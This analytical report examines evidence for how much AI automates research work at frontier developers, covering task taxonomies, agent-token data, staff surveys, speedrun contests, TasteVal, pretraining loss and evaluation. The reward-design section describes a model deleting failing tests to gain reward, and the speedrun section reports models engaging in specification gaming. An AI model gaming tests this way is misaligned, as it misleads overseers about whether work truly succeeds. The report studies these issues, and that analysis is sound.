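Epoch AI split a task on its list when AI would plausibly automate the task's parts at very different times. It also divided the list more finely where tasks need "taste", for example to judge whether a post-training recipe deserves a larger trial, because people disagree about how soon AI will have it.

Each task then gets a rating for how far current AI automates it:

| Rating | Level | Meaning |
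|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | Handy for lookups or polishing text, but the work is done as before |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Leads | Does most of the task from a broad request; a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

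Finding the grader bug would rate a 4 on this scale, because the researcher only asked why the run had stalled and then approved the answer. Choosing where to restart would rate a 0. Anthropic's September index used nearly the same levels.

Epoch AI built the list from published literature and brainstorming, and calls the ratings quite subjective. The ratings reflect what outsiders think AI can do for a frontier developer, and staff who use unreleased models may see something different. Averaging the ratings could also mislead. Sixty tasks rated 3 have the same average as thirty rated 5 and thirty rated 1, but in the second case AI does half the tasks with hardly anyone involved. A simple average would also give writing a memo the same weight as choosing a training recipe.

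Epoch AI hopes that a later version could yield a trend worth extrapolating, but it also foresees problems with extrapolation. Nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over before progress sped up dramatically. Some tasks may disappear, since AI systems may not need memos to keep each other informed, and new ones will appear. If future systems make progress in a way that looks nothing like today's research, a list of today's tasks would not capture it.

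### Why Epoch AI left out training stages

Epoch AI considered organising the list by pretraining, post-training and inference, but decided against it for two reasons. Many tasks, such as writing code for experiments, would appear under several stages. Others would fit under none, partly because real training processes are much messier than a simple sequence from pretraining to post-training.

The repetition is awkward in a list but does little harm in a set of measurements. If experiment code appears under both pretraining and post-training, a company can record a number for each and see a difference that a single average would hide. Epoch AI's own rule for splitting tasks may even require this, because AI could automate parts of the task at different times, for example by taking over experiment code for reinforcement learning a year before experiment code for pretraining. Whether that is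 happening is an empirical question, and a company can't answer it with a taxonomy that leaves out stages.

Tasks that fit no stage are a more serious problem. A cluster scheduler serves every stage, and a company may use the same test of coding ability to choose pretraining data and later to evaluate the finished product. The company could add a category for shared work, but if half of its engineers ended up there, the stage figures would describe only the other half. The amount of shared work probably depends on what the company counts. Stage labels work well for computing power, since a large training run has a purpose and a reserved block of chips, but much less well for staff hours, since people move between stages during the day.

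Epoch AI says the scheme it rejected may still be workable. Its choice makes sense for a list meant to track which skills AI has acquired. Measuring how far AI has taken over the making of the next base model also requires dividing the work by training stage.

### OpenAI's agent tokens by task

OpenAI soon used Epoch AI's taxonomy in its September report, sorting the coding-agent tokens from its research organisation between January and August 2026 by kind of work. Use grew in every category, including code for research and infrastructure, which dominated in January. Technical help and the monitoring of runs also rose notably, while planning's share stayed minimal.

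Some evidence outside the token data fits the rise in technical help. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions to work on other improvements. Posts also declined on one of the main internal technical support channels, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people.

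This is in some ways better evidence than the token counts, because it records work that people stopped doing. It also shows a problem with sorting AI use by team. When researchers ask an agent questions that support staff used to answer, the tokens are counted under the researchers' team, but some of the hours saved are the support staff's. A table of agent use by team would credit those hours to the wrong team.

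Token counts measure how much agents wrote about monitoring, but not how much monitoring people still did themselves, so AI's share of a category remains unknown even if its token count grows tenfold. The counts also depend on how wordy the work is. Suppose an agent writes 50,000 tokens while looking for the grader bug, then 200 tokens recommending where to restart. The recommendation is 0.4% of the output, even if the researcher follows it exactly. A small share for planning could therefore mean that agents have no part in planning, or that plans are short. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, which makes the first explanation more likely, but the token data alone can't establish it.

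OpenAI's data on whether agents succeed have a related gap, because its classifier estimated success only on tasks where it could find a true outcome. People can see whether a run recovers, but they may never learn whether a different research plan would have been better. Success rates therefore probably cover monitoring and debugging far better than research decisions.

Even a perfect log of agent work would not measure uplift. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) treats the estimated time savings among METR staff as only a soft upper bound on uplift, and running many agents at once may have raised those savings.

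### Anthropic's breakdown by team

Anthropic has published figures by team and task together at least once, in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). The study combined a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. The best models available then were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, so its figures are long out of date, but the method is still useful.

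On average, the people surveyed said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. By task, 55% used Claude every day for debugging, 42% for understanding existing code and 37% for building new features. High-level design was among the less frequent uses and had the smallest reported gains. In the interviews, people said they kept strategic thinking and decisions about taste for themselves, though many expected this to change.

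In a sample of transcripts, code design and planning rose from 1.0% of Claude Code use in February to 9.9% in August, and new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%. These shares don't measure total volume. The increases may reflect teams adopting Claude Code for new purposes, as well as any improvement in the model.

For the breakdown by team, Anthropic gave each August transcript one main coding task and sorted the results by the user's team:

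- On the pretraining team, 54.6% of use went on building new features, much of it to run extra experiments.
- The security team spent 48.9% on understanding code, to work out the security implications of different parts of the codebase.
- Non-technical staff spent 51.5% on debugging, for instance of network faults, and 12.7% on data science.
- Front-end development (the visible part of software) had its highest shares on the alignment and safety team, at 7.5%, and the post-training team, at 7.4%, often for charts of their data.

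The 54.6% is a share of the pretraining team's Claude use, and the team may have used Claude for most of its work or hardly any. Each team's figures add up to 100% however much it used Claude, so they can't show which team AI helped most. They do show that one task label can cover very different work. A company-wide figure for debugging, for example, might combine a non-technical employee fixing a network connection with a post-training researcher fixing a stalled run that is wasting thousands of chips.

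A split by team also revealed some work that would not otherwise have been done. Anthropic says the pretraining team ran many experiments it would not have had time for, and staff overall estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work was work they would not otherwise have done. The importance of this extra work could vary greatly between teams, because another pretraining experiment could improve the next model, while a nicer chart probably won't.

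The survey would have been a poor source for team figures. Anthropic got 68 of its responses through open Slack posts and the other 64 by messaging 207 people on 20 teams, or about three replies per team. Responses weren't anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to answer. Anthropic published its results by task and for all respondents together.

### METR's survey by activity

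Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers from a wide range of employers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked how they divided their working time between activities and how much they used AI in each. A split by task needs this data, but the May report gives no results by activity. METR notes that one could use the answers to estimate a plausible range of uplift for each person and check it against what the person claimed.

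The figures METR published show why a breakdown by activity matters. METR asked separately about speed (how long the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful work the person now delivers). The median speed gain was 3 times, while the median value gain ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across three wordings of the question. In METR's example of the gap, a person spends a tenth of the week on a small website that would have taken thirty times as long by hand, and works at the old pace for the rest. The week then holds 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 weeks of old-style work, so the speed gain is 3.9. But the website may have been worth very little, and nobody would have built it without AI. Figures by activity would show that the whole speed gain came from the website.

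However, people may not be able to supply such figures reliably. METR scored every response for signs of bad data, and the most common sign by far was an impossible division of working time. One check flagged people whose minimum estimates for each activity added up to 150% of their time or more. METR removed only 10 of 359 responses, but the problem arose in the question that a task split relies on. METR also used a convenience sample, with a response rate of about 2% among most people it emailed. For surveys inside AI companies, METR recommends questions about value and suggests asking managers or productivity researchers before individual staff.

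### The splits in Chan and colleagues' metrics

Software could record people's time instead. Chan and colleagues, whose March 2026 paper proposes 14 metrics for AI R&D automation, suggest a tool that tracks a researcher's screen activity and sorts it into categories. These include coding, designing experiments, monitoring them and attending meetings, with separate categories for directing AI assistants, reviewing their output and debugging it. In the stalled run, the tool would record some monitoring and then a lot of reviewing. A similar shift across many researchers would be strong evidence of automation. The tool would miss thinking done away from the screen, and some employees would object to the surveillance.

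The 14 metrics divide the work in different ways. The headcount metric counts staff by team, such as pretraining or trust and safety, and leaves out those who build products on top of existing models. That exclusion alone would remove much of the product work that can dominate a company-wide average. A fall in headcount could mean that AI has replaced people. But Chan and colleagues point out that human labour may become more valuable until the last tasks are automated, so a team could grow even as AI takes over most of its former work.

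Computing power is divided mainly by stage. The proposed categories are pretraining, mid-training (between pretraining and post-training), post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment. Internal inference includes running the company's own coding agents. If internal inference grows faster than the computing power that serves customers, AI is probably doing more of the research, whereas growth in both may only mean that the company is expanding. Most of the stalled run's computing power would be counted under post-training, but the agent's part would be counted under internal inference, separately from the run it repaired.

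Staff surveys measure uplift by task, covering coding, experiment design, literature review, data analysis, writing and the review of AI output. Chan and colleagues also want to compare uplift between teams, such as safety and pretraining, to see whether AI is speeding up one more than the other. Another metric is the number of defects in AI-generated work, grouped by how closely people reviewed it. The suggested samples include code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of how somebody monitored a training run.

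Using different units is sensible, because a company organizes people into teams and reserves chips for runs, while AI's usefulness varies by task. But it makes the figures hard to relate to each other. If the pretraining team shrinks while uplift on coding rises across the company, nobody can tell whether the two are connected. The time-tracking metric has the same drawback, since the paper proposes reporting the mean and median over all researchers, not for each team.

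### A grid of teams and tasks

A grid with a row for each team and a column for each task would connect some of these figures. It would also contain more information than separate figures for teams and tasks. The table gives AI's share of the work at two invented companies, each with a training team and a product team that split their hours equally between writing code and monitoring systems.

| Team and task | Company A | Company B |
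|---|---|---|
| Training team, writing code | 100% | 60% |
| Training team, monitoring | 0% | 40% |
| Product team, writing code | 60% | 100% |
| Product team, monitoring | 40% | 0% |

Both companies would report an AI share of 50% for each team, 80% for writing code and 20% for monitoring. But people at company A no longer write any training code, while people at company B still write two fifths of it. Only the full grid shows this difference, which matters to anyone worried about whether staff still understand the code that makes the next model.

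A larger grid leaves more cells undetermined. Five workstreams and Epoch AI's six categories make 30 cells, but publishing the two splits separately gives only eleven numbers. If the weights are known, one of those numbers follows from the other ten, so 20 cells could still vary independently, as long as every cell stays between 0% and 100%.

Filling in the cells mostly depends on having enough data. A survey with three respondents per team is too small, but agent logs can work because every session already has a user and a classifier can add the task. Anthropic did this for coding tasks in 2025. OpenAI has published agent use by department and by research task only separately, as in the example of the two invented companies. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the human hours for each cell. Without them, a grid shows what each team uses AI for, but not how much of the team's work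 AI does.

A grid would still put the stalled run under infrastructure, because the researcher works there. A company could avoid this by labeling every agent session and every block of tracked time with a team, a stage, a task and a cost, then grouping the same records in whichever way a question requires. To study post-training, it would select every record with that stage label, which would include the infrastructure researcher's three hours.

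## Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining and post-training teams shape the next model more directly than anyone else at a frontier developer, but developers have published very little about how much of these teams' work AI does. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which AI systems work on much smaller training problems. How far those tests apply to a real team depends on what the team does and how quickly it discovers its mistakes.

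### What the two teams do

Before a large pretraining run starts, a team has to choose the network's size, its architecture (how its parts are arranged), the amount of training data, and the mix of web pages, books, code and other text. Pretraining researchers study these choices mainly by training small models and comparing their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". If that probability is 40%, the loss on the word is −ln(0.4), or about 0.92. The average over a whole test set is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity.

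The hard part is using small models to predict how a large one will perform. Loss usually falls as a power law in compute, so researchers fit a curve to small runs and extend it. Suppose design A has a loss of *C*^−0.05 and design B a loss of 1.1 × *C*^−0.07, where *C* is compute as a multiple of the smallest test run and both losses are measured above the floor that no model could beat. In the smallest run, A has the lower loss, at 1.00 against 1.10. At a hundred times the compute the two are nearly equal, and at ten thousand times B is lower, at 0.58 against 0.63. A team that trusted the small test would build the worse model and might never find out, because few companies would pay to train a frontier model twice.

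Post-training staff work on the finished base model. They choose example answers and build reinforcement-learning environments, each of which combines a task, the tools the model may use and a program that scores the attempt. They also decide what the score should reward, and they read a lot of output to see what the model has learned. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, a newsletter article, notes that larger developers often have a separate team for reasoning. Curating data probably takes the most hours on a post-training project, because looking after a run is mostly waiting.

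### Why a few lines of training code matter

If a company pretrains a model on 20 trillion tokens and raises the share of program code in the data from 20% to 25%, it replaces a trillion tokens of other data with code. The change may be one number in a configuration file. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from "fairly boring work" like this.

Small changes to a reward can also have large effects. Suppose a coding environment rewards the model for the fraction of tests its program passes, and the model can edit the test files. The model can then get the full reward by deleting the failing tests, and reinforcement learning strengthens rewarded behavior. The model may learn to tamper with tests in general and later do so in customers' code. A one-line check that the test files are unchanged could prevent this.

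Such small changes matter because every copy of the model runs on the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Headcount is a poor guide to influence too. According to Interconnects, a company can easily add staff to acquire data or build evaluations, but it can't spread the final decisions on architecture and data over many more people. The few people who make those decisions would barely affect a company-wide average, whether it was weighted by lines or by hours.

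### Few large runs and many small ones

According to Interconnects, pretraining teams have only a few big runs a year and must have each improvement ready for one of them, while post-training teams can add improvements more or less continuously. OpenAI has published pretraining results for 13 models over roughly four years, or about three a year, though some of the models may share a base.

The article gives figures for one post-training project, Tülu 3, which the non-profit institute Ai2 built on Meta's Llama 3.1 models between July and November 2024. The team evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints (saved versions of a model). Some were intermediate versions or competitors' models, but hundreds came from separate experimental runs, mostly on the smallest model.

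| Model size | Share of experiments | H100 chips per run | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | about 80% or more | 8 or 32 | under a day |
| 70 billion | about 19% | 32 or 64 | 2–3 days |
| 405 billion | a handful | 256 | several days |

Post-training's short experiment cycle matters more here than the larger scale at which a frontier developer works. An agent can try a new reward on a small model, see the score the next morning and try again, hundreds of times in a few months. Agents can also help pretraining researchers with small experiments, but the main run takes months to produce one result. Post-training teams will therefore probably learn much sooner whether they can trust an agent's judgement.

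Interconnects calls computing power the biggest bottleneck in projects like Tülu 3. If the chips are always busy, an agent that writes experiment code ten times faster adds little, but one that picks better experiments gets more out of every chip-hour. It therefore helps to separate execution (implementing, running and tuning an experiment that somebody has already specified) from choice (deciding which experiment to run, what its result means and what to scale up). Anthropic made a similar distinction in June, reporting that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but that large gaps remained in choosing goals.

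### Speeding up small pretraining runs

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that resembles small-scale pretraining research. Contestants train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips as fast as they can. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of about 31 times.

In April 2026 METR classified all 77 records by how deep the idea was and where it came from. A "shallow" change might be upgrading a software library or tuning a setting, while a "moderate" one takes some expertise to adapt a known technique. Together, shallow and moderate changes made training about 21 times faster, while deeper ideas made it only about 1.5 times faster. By origin, ideas taken straight from papers or libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest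 1.6. Some inventions were also useful outside the contest, which these factors don't measure. The Muon optimizer, a new way of updating a model's weights, came from the third record and later helped to train large models such as Kimi K2.

Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, and none as invented. One of the agents, Station, also found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas, especially since a random selection of recent human records would look much the same. The record list also omits failed attempts and doesn't show how closely people directed the agents.

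Those agents date from late 2025 and early 2026, and models have improved since. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* compares newer models on a similar contest to train an image classifier quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the strongest existing solution. They started from an older one, and most of their speedup came from cutting its training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9.0 and 9.75. Fable introduced new ideas, but as the title indicates, it also led in specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a goal while missing its purpose. A team that asked such a model to raise a score would have to check how the model did so.

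METR uses a constrained version of the contest, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, to test models before release. It was one of five tasks METR (2026) used to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Claude Mythos 5.2's strong result on the speedrun was one of the main reasons METR (2026) placed it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR still thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this.

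A model can train faster because its code runs faster or because it learns more from each step. The AI company Prime Intellect measures only the second by scoring agents on training steps instead of minutes. Its agents start from a version that needs 3,290 steps, and the latest record claim is 2,600. GPT-5.5, one of the lower-placed entrants, reached 3,234 in about a day, closing 8.1% of the gap. This gain was small, although the same model can make training code run faster.

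Anthropic's own test measures only how fast training code runs. With each new release, the company gives Claude code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4x speedup.

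A pretraining team should not expect anything close to a 52-fold speedup on its main run, because specialists have already optimised that code. If the run uses 40% of its chips' theoretical peak, no rewrite that keeps the calculation the same can make it more than 2.5 times as fast. The main run also uses thousands of chips, which fail and have to exchange data in ways that a small job never tests. The 52-fold result is better evidence about the many small experiments that researchers write quickly and seldom optimise. The human effort those experiments take could fall by a very large amount.

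### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Speedruns are small, but in November 2026 OpenAI published results from its real base models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most AI techniques harness the intelligence of a model trained to predict a very large body of data, so developers should track how well their models predict. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. These losses mean that the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

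*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) gives METR's interpretation of the data. The test set was a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would predict a gradual slowdown if computing power grew at a steady rate.

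One explanation for the break, simpler than crediting AI researchers, is that most of it came from ordinary human research and a delayed scale-up of pretraining. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it released a model code-named Spud in about March 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, described the model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have scaled up quickly with computing power it already had. gw thinks METR should have included this possibility in its report.

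The timing supports gw, at least for the start of the break. Outsiders estimate that a very large training run takes three to four months, so OpenAI probably settled much of the design in 2025 for a model released in February or March 2026. Its agents' total running time didn't overtake its researchers' working time until June 2026. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also thinks an avalanche of pretraining advances may come in 2027, so he seems to expect the larger effect later.

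The models released since the summer are harder to explain this way. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, although factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. Loss data can't show how much AI contributed, because loss would fall the same way whether people or agents found the improvement.

There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that the test set is small and that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. The token change could distort the early points but is unlikely to cause a break in 2026. If the test set includes code written by agents, newer models might also predict it well because it resembles their own output.

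Two broader capability indices do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a METR hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a much better base model doesn't automatically become a much better finished model, and part of the result depends on what happens after pretraining.

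### Post-training

OpenAI's figures are also some of the best public evidence of what post-training contributes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the later reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but a capability score of 149, up from 127. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Since then pretraining has improved rapidly again. An outsider who tracked only one of the two teams would therefore have missed either most of the progress in those three years or much of it in 2026.

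Limits on one kind of work could also push effort into the other. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but noted that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. A company held to a limit on pretraining loss would have a reason to get more from reinforcement learning, despite the alignment problems that brings.

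There is less direct evidence about AI's part in post-training than in pretraining. The clearest comes from a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed roughly 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

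Random assignment is a strength because it keeps keener or more skilled people from choosing the newer model, and nobody has to guess how long the work would have taken otherwise. But the pilot compared two AI models, so it measures only how much better one is than the other as an assistant. The uplift over working without AI could be far larger. The pilot also set a measurable goal in advance, the script's running time. If work of this kind takes up a fifth of a post-training researcher's week, doing it 1.8 times as fast makes the whole week only 1.1 times as productive.

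Speeding up a script doesn't involve the main decisions of post-training, such as which answers to train on and what to reward. A closer test would have to give an agent a base model and let it choose the data and the method, as PostTrainBench does. Even then, a benchmark needs a score that somebody has already chosen, whereas a developer that wants its model to be honest about uncertainty, or to know when to ask a question, first has to work out how to recognise success.

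### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to measure choice separately from execution. Its eight new research problems include choosing pretraining data, pretraining language models, fine-tuning, modelling human preferences and protecting models against adversarial prompts. The model under test describes each experiment in words but never writes the code for it. A separate coding agent (always Claude Opus 4.8) runs the experiment on a single H100 and reports the result, and the model then decides what to try next. A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total.

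Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each problem, with the same budget and coding agent but no AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. Models were compared with the best human attempt on each problem. A model's score is the computing power the expert needs to reach a result divided by the computing power the model needs, so if the expert needs 40 chip-hours and the model needs 20, the model scores 2.

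Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so it used experiments more efficiently than the best experts. Frontier models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. A run cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

This is strong evidence that AI can choose experiments well on small problems with a clear score. Several other findings are less favorable. The quality of the models' final results, however much computing power they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models have become much quicker at reaching a good answer, but the best answer they can reach is improving more slowly. A frontier developer with a huge budget for experiments may care more about the quality of the best answer than about how quickly models reach a good one.

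Models were also worse than the experts at telling whether a result was real. The best human researchers began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Mistaking noise for progress wastes a few chip-hours on a small problem, but it could lead a pretraining team to commit months of computing power to a change that doesn't help.

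Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the models' results depended on the clear score by withholding it on four of the problems. Without the validation data, the models had to work out for themselves how to judge progress. Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, though with only four problems neither fall was statistically significant. If Opus 5.5 also lost about half of its advantage, it would be roughly level with the experts. That comparison would still favor the experts, who had the clear score.

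Pretraining researchers can use loss as a clear score, but they need results that hold at a scale thousands of times larger than a single chip. Post-training researchers can test on models much closer to the final size, but they often have to invent a score. The main TasteVal result leaves out both difficulties. It also averages over problems on which a model's score often differed by orders of magnitude, so it can't show whether AI is better at choosing pretraining experiments or post-training ones.

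Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas, classifying a submission as "invented" if some structural part of it did not exist in the literature. They found none among 540 official submissions from 18 models, and none among roughly 1,600 experiments from the best runs. The human submissions contained none either. Of these, 72% combined published methods, 20% followed a known recipe and 8% changed a published component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent anything. In the NanoGPT speedrun, where people worked for almost two years, a third of the records after the first 20 contained an idea invented there.

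Anthropic has tested how well Claude models choose the next step in its researchers' real work. It took Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. It rated Opus 4.5's choice better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

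Anthropic picked moments when the person had gone wrong, so 64% doesn't mean that Claude usually has better judgement than its researchers. The trend is more informative than the level, although with 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points. Using Claude as the judge may also have favoured Claude. The cases were choices about the next step in one session. Such choices matter to both teams every day, but they are much smaller than the choice of what to pretrain next.

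None of these tests covers choosing the research problem. Epoch AI has attempted a broader answer with a test called InnovationEval, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) summarised the early evidence as "No". Anthropic has replied to this kind of doubt by arguing that progress depends less on brilliant choices than people think. Major ideas such as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. The NanoGPT records partly support this, because shallow and moderate changes produced most of the speedup. But the contest rewarded gains at one small, fixed size. At a frontier developer, somebody still has to choose between designs before anyone can run them at full scale, and a wrong choice could cancel out many small improvements.

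### The missing figures

No frontier developer appears to have published AI's share of the work in its pretraining or post-training team. Anthropic's 2025 breakdown of Claude use by team comes closest, but it doesn't give that share for any team. The tests suggest that AI probably does a large share of the execution in both teams and makes a much smaller share of the larger choices, but this is an inference from small problems.

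Companies may worry about helping competitors. According to METR, Anthropic described its redactions to the October assessment as removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason to withhold a data mixture or a reward design, which a competitor could copy, but a much weaker reason to withhold a percentage. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's loss figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, and published them anyway. The share of experiments that agents designed or ran would probably reveal less.

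## Infrastructure, evaluation, safety research and product code

The training teams rely on other staff for working clusters, tests that show whether a change helped, and the safety work they need before going further. Product teams bring in money that helps pay for all this. Developers have described more cases of AI use in these workstreams than in training, but they have published hardly any figures for AI's share of the work.

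### Infrastructure

Infrastructure staff schedule training jobs, move data, write the software that splits a model across many chips, and diagnose crashes. Agents are well suited to fixing crashes because they can read the logs, change one setting and restart the job, and checking whether it then runs doesn't require good research taste.

At Anthropic, a debugging flag crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the incident. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one environment setting at a time, until it isolated the flag, then reliably reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic puts the incident in its most open-ended tier of tasks, where Claude's success rate rose from roughly 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. A Claude model judged which sessions succeeded, and the mix of tasks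 can shift, so the exact rate is less certain than the direction of change. The Rundown AI describes another case in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

Agents' performance also varies within infrastructure work. OpenAI's agents do far better at checking training runs than at writing complex inference code, which has to be fast on particular chips, handle many requests at once and leave the model's answers unchanged. Agents may do worse at inference code because a change can pass a quick test and still fail under load. A single figure for infrastructure would average these two kinds of work.

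Demand for human help fell at OpenAI, both at office hours and in a main support channel, which is broader evidence than any one incident. OpenAI says that experiments per active experimenter rose over the same period to their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, so researchers were probably not asking fewer questions because they were doing less. More reliable systems may explain part of the decline, since the team that stopped its office hours went on to improve other systems. But OpenAI's staff also report that agents excel at troubleshooting research infrastructure.

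Faster repair helps every team that trains models. If a cluster runs for 480 hours between serious faults and each fault stops work for 60 hours, the cluster is available 89% of the time. An agent that cuts each stoppage to two hours would raise availability to 99.6% and give the training teams together about 12% more compute from the same chips. This makes infrastructure something of an exception, because AI assistance with research usually leaves the supply of compute unchanged. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, 12% more compute would speed up progress by about 5%, not counting the time researchers save by waiting less. The real gain from the flag incident may have been smaller, because engineers can often reverse a bad upgrade before they know why it failed.

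Infrastructure faults spread just as widely. When OpenAI shut down and then restricted a training service in July, the computing power going to reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. A count of merged code might not have reflected any of these disruptions.

People may also lose the knowledge they need when an agent can't fix something. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed understanding that lets them spot errors. One Anthropic employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Another said that small favours between colleagues, such as help with a script, kept them aware of each other, and that Claude has partly replaced those favours. Fewer requests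 in a support channel save time, but infrastructure staff also hear less about what goes wrong.

### Evaluation

Evaluation scores help to decide which improvements go into a core training run and whether the company can safely release the result.

Agents can take over much of the work of running tests, which resembles other infrastructure work, but designing good tests is getting harder. Scores on SWE-bench, a standard test of fixing real software bugs, rose from the low single digits to saturation in two years. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, scores rose from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months. In November, METR staff also concluded that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

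Cost is one reason developers have a strong incentive to let AI write and grade the tests. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with about a 50% success rate. It was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks of that length, to see how long they take, would require less than seven hours of human work for the first model and 1,200 hours for the second. The horizon has been doubling roughly every four months, and the cost of this method doubles with it.

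An improvement in evaluation could affect the next model more than evaluation's small share of code suggests. For example, if 100 of 1,000 proposed changes to a training recipe help, a test that passes 80% of the helpful changes and 10% of the others will let through 80 helpful changes and 90 useless or harmful ones. A test that passes only 2% of the others would cut the 90 to 18. If agents propose ten times as many changes but the tests stay the same, the training teams get ten times as many mistakes along with the extra improvements.

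A high AI share in evaluation can also make the results harder to trust, depending on which part of the work AI does. If an agent launches a thousand test runs and collects the scores, the worst likely outcome is that a night of runs has to be repeated. The risk is greater when a model decides what the right answers are, or whether a reply was honest, because its errors become part of the standard used to evaluate its successor.

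Those errors may be hard to catch with another copy of the same model. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 5% of the questions it writes. A reviewer who catches four in five of these leaves mistakes in 1% of the questions. If the reviewer is the same model and shares the misunderstanding behind most of the mistakes, it might catch only one in five, leaving mistakes in 4%. The extra errors would matter most near the top of the scale, where successive models may differ by only a few points.

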